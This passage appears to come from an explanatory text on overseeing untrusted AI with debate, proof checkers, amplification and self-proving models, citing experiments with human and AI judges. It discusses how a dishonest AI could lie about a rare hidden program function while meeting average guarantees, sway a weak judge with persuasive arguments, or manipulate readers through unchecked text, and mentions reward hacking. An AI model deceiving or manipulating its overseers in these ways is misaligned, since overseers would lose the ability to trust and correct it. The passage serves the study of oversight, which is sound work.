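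A more serious limitation when the AI is hostile is that the guarantee against false answers holds only on average over many questions, whereas a proof checker's soundness applies to every proof. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time could satisfy the average guarantee and still lie about the one program in a thousand that contains a hidden function.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem's proof invalid. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

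### Experiments with judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit and had to decide which of two AIs had named the digit correctly. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the AIs chose them. The AI arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance and stick to it.

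Language models made it possible to test debates in ordinary language. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in tests where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after a debate, to separate its effect from what they already knew:

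| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, in one setting | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the same setting | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The improvement for people is encouraging, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. In most settings, the weaker AI judges didn't benefit as people did. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that debate does no harm.

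Researchers have also used debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared three formats with a deliberately weakened AI judge. In the first, Alice argued alone. In the second, Bob replied, and in the third, Alice also answered his reply. Each added turn improved the results. Training with the weakened judge and three turns gave almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and two. However, Bob could easily sway the judge, which is worrying if Bob is dishonest.

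A stronger AI may also win more of its dishonest debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues tested four forms of oversight. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, debate had the highest success rate, but all four became less successful as the AI grew stronger. A stronger AI is also better at finding bugs in a proof checker, but people can fix a known bug, while they can't fix a judge's tendency to believe a persuasive argument.

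All these figures are averages over questions whose answers the researchers knew. They provide little evidence about whether debate would expose a single carefully hidden function in a program nobody has examined.

### Using the schemes together

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in one lemma, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute until a judge who doesn't know the subject can check one small inference. If the proof is formal, a checker can confirm every inference without a debate. People could save debate for questions the checker can't settle, such as whether the specification and the world model are right.

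Suppose Alice proposes the faulty rule for the hospital's drug pump, which limits the dose in each hour on the clock. Bob can win by pointing to two full doses given ten minutes apart, one before the hour and one after. For the water tank, he might produce a rainfall record that contradicts Alice's limit on the inflow. In each case, a person can check a single example. After the debate, the generator has to prove that its output meets the agreed rule.

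Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a version of debate that could be a starting point. Alice proposes a plan and justifies each step, and Bob can challenge any step. In the combined scheme, Alice's plan would be a specification or a list of assumptions about the world. Debate could then support two premises of the proof scheme, that the proved statement captures safety and that the world model is accurate enough.

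Using debate to check the specification would be better than using it to check every program separately. People could spend weeks on one specification, bring in several AIs as critics, and then use it for thousands of outputs. But the absence of an objection is weak evidence that the specification is right. If Alice and Bob both know about the new dam upstream and neither mentions it, the judge will approve a model that leaves it out.

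Debate also weakens the premise that only checked outputs from the generator reach the world, because the judge has to read the AIs' unchecked arguments. Irving and colleagues would keep each statement short, because they doubt that a single short sentence could manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. People could also use one AI for the debate and another for the proofs, although this helps less if the two are copies of the same model.

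Amplification could help people write a specification by splitting "safe" into questions about doses, alarms and power cuts. It could also help the generator find a proof, which the method assumes it can do. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem similarly divided the work into thousands of smaller theorems. Lean checked that those pieces fitted together, but nothing comparable checks the pieces when people use amplification to write a specification.

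Another combination is to train an AI to convince a fixed verifier. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then use an interactive proof to show that the answer is right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people specify the verifier by hand, and it checks every answer while the model is in use. Chen and colleagues explain that the verifier has the usual soundness guarantee, so even a dishonest model is very unlikely to get a false answer accepted. The model's ability to prove its correct answers is guaranteed only on average, over the questions people are likely to ask.

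This suits an untrusted AI because, if the training fails, the verifier rejects more correct answers but doesn't accept more false ones. Self-proving models could therefore support the premise that the generator can find proofs. The interactive method could also help when a safe output has no short ordinary proof, which is why one supporter of a sealed AI wanted to use it for negative answers. It doesn't help with the specification or the world model, because Amit and colleagues deal with questions that already have an exact mathematical form.

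Interactive proofs are also less convincing to outsiders, who can't tell from a record whether the AI knew the questions in advance. In the cola test, a list of 20 correct answers proves nothing to someone who suspects that you told your friend which brand was in the glass. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was a finished file that dozens of people could recheck on their own computers.
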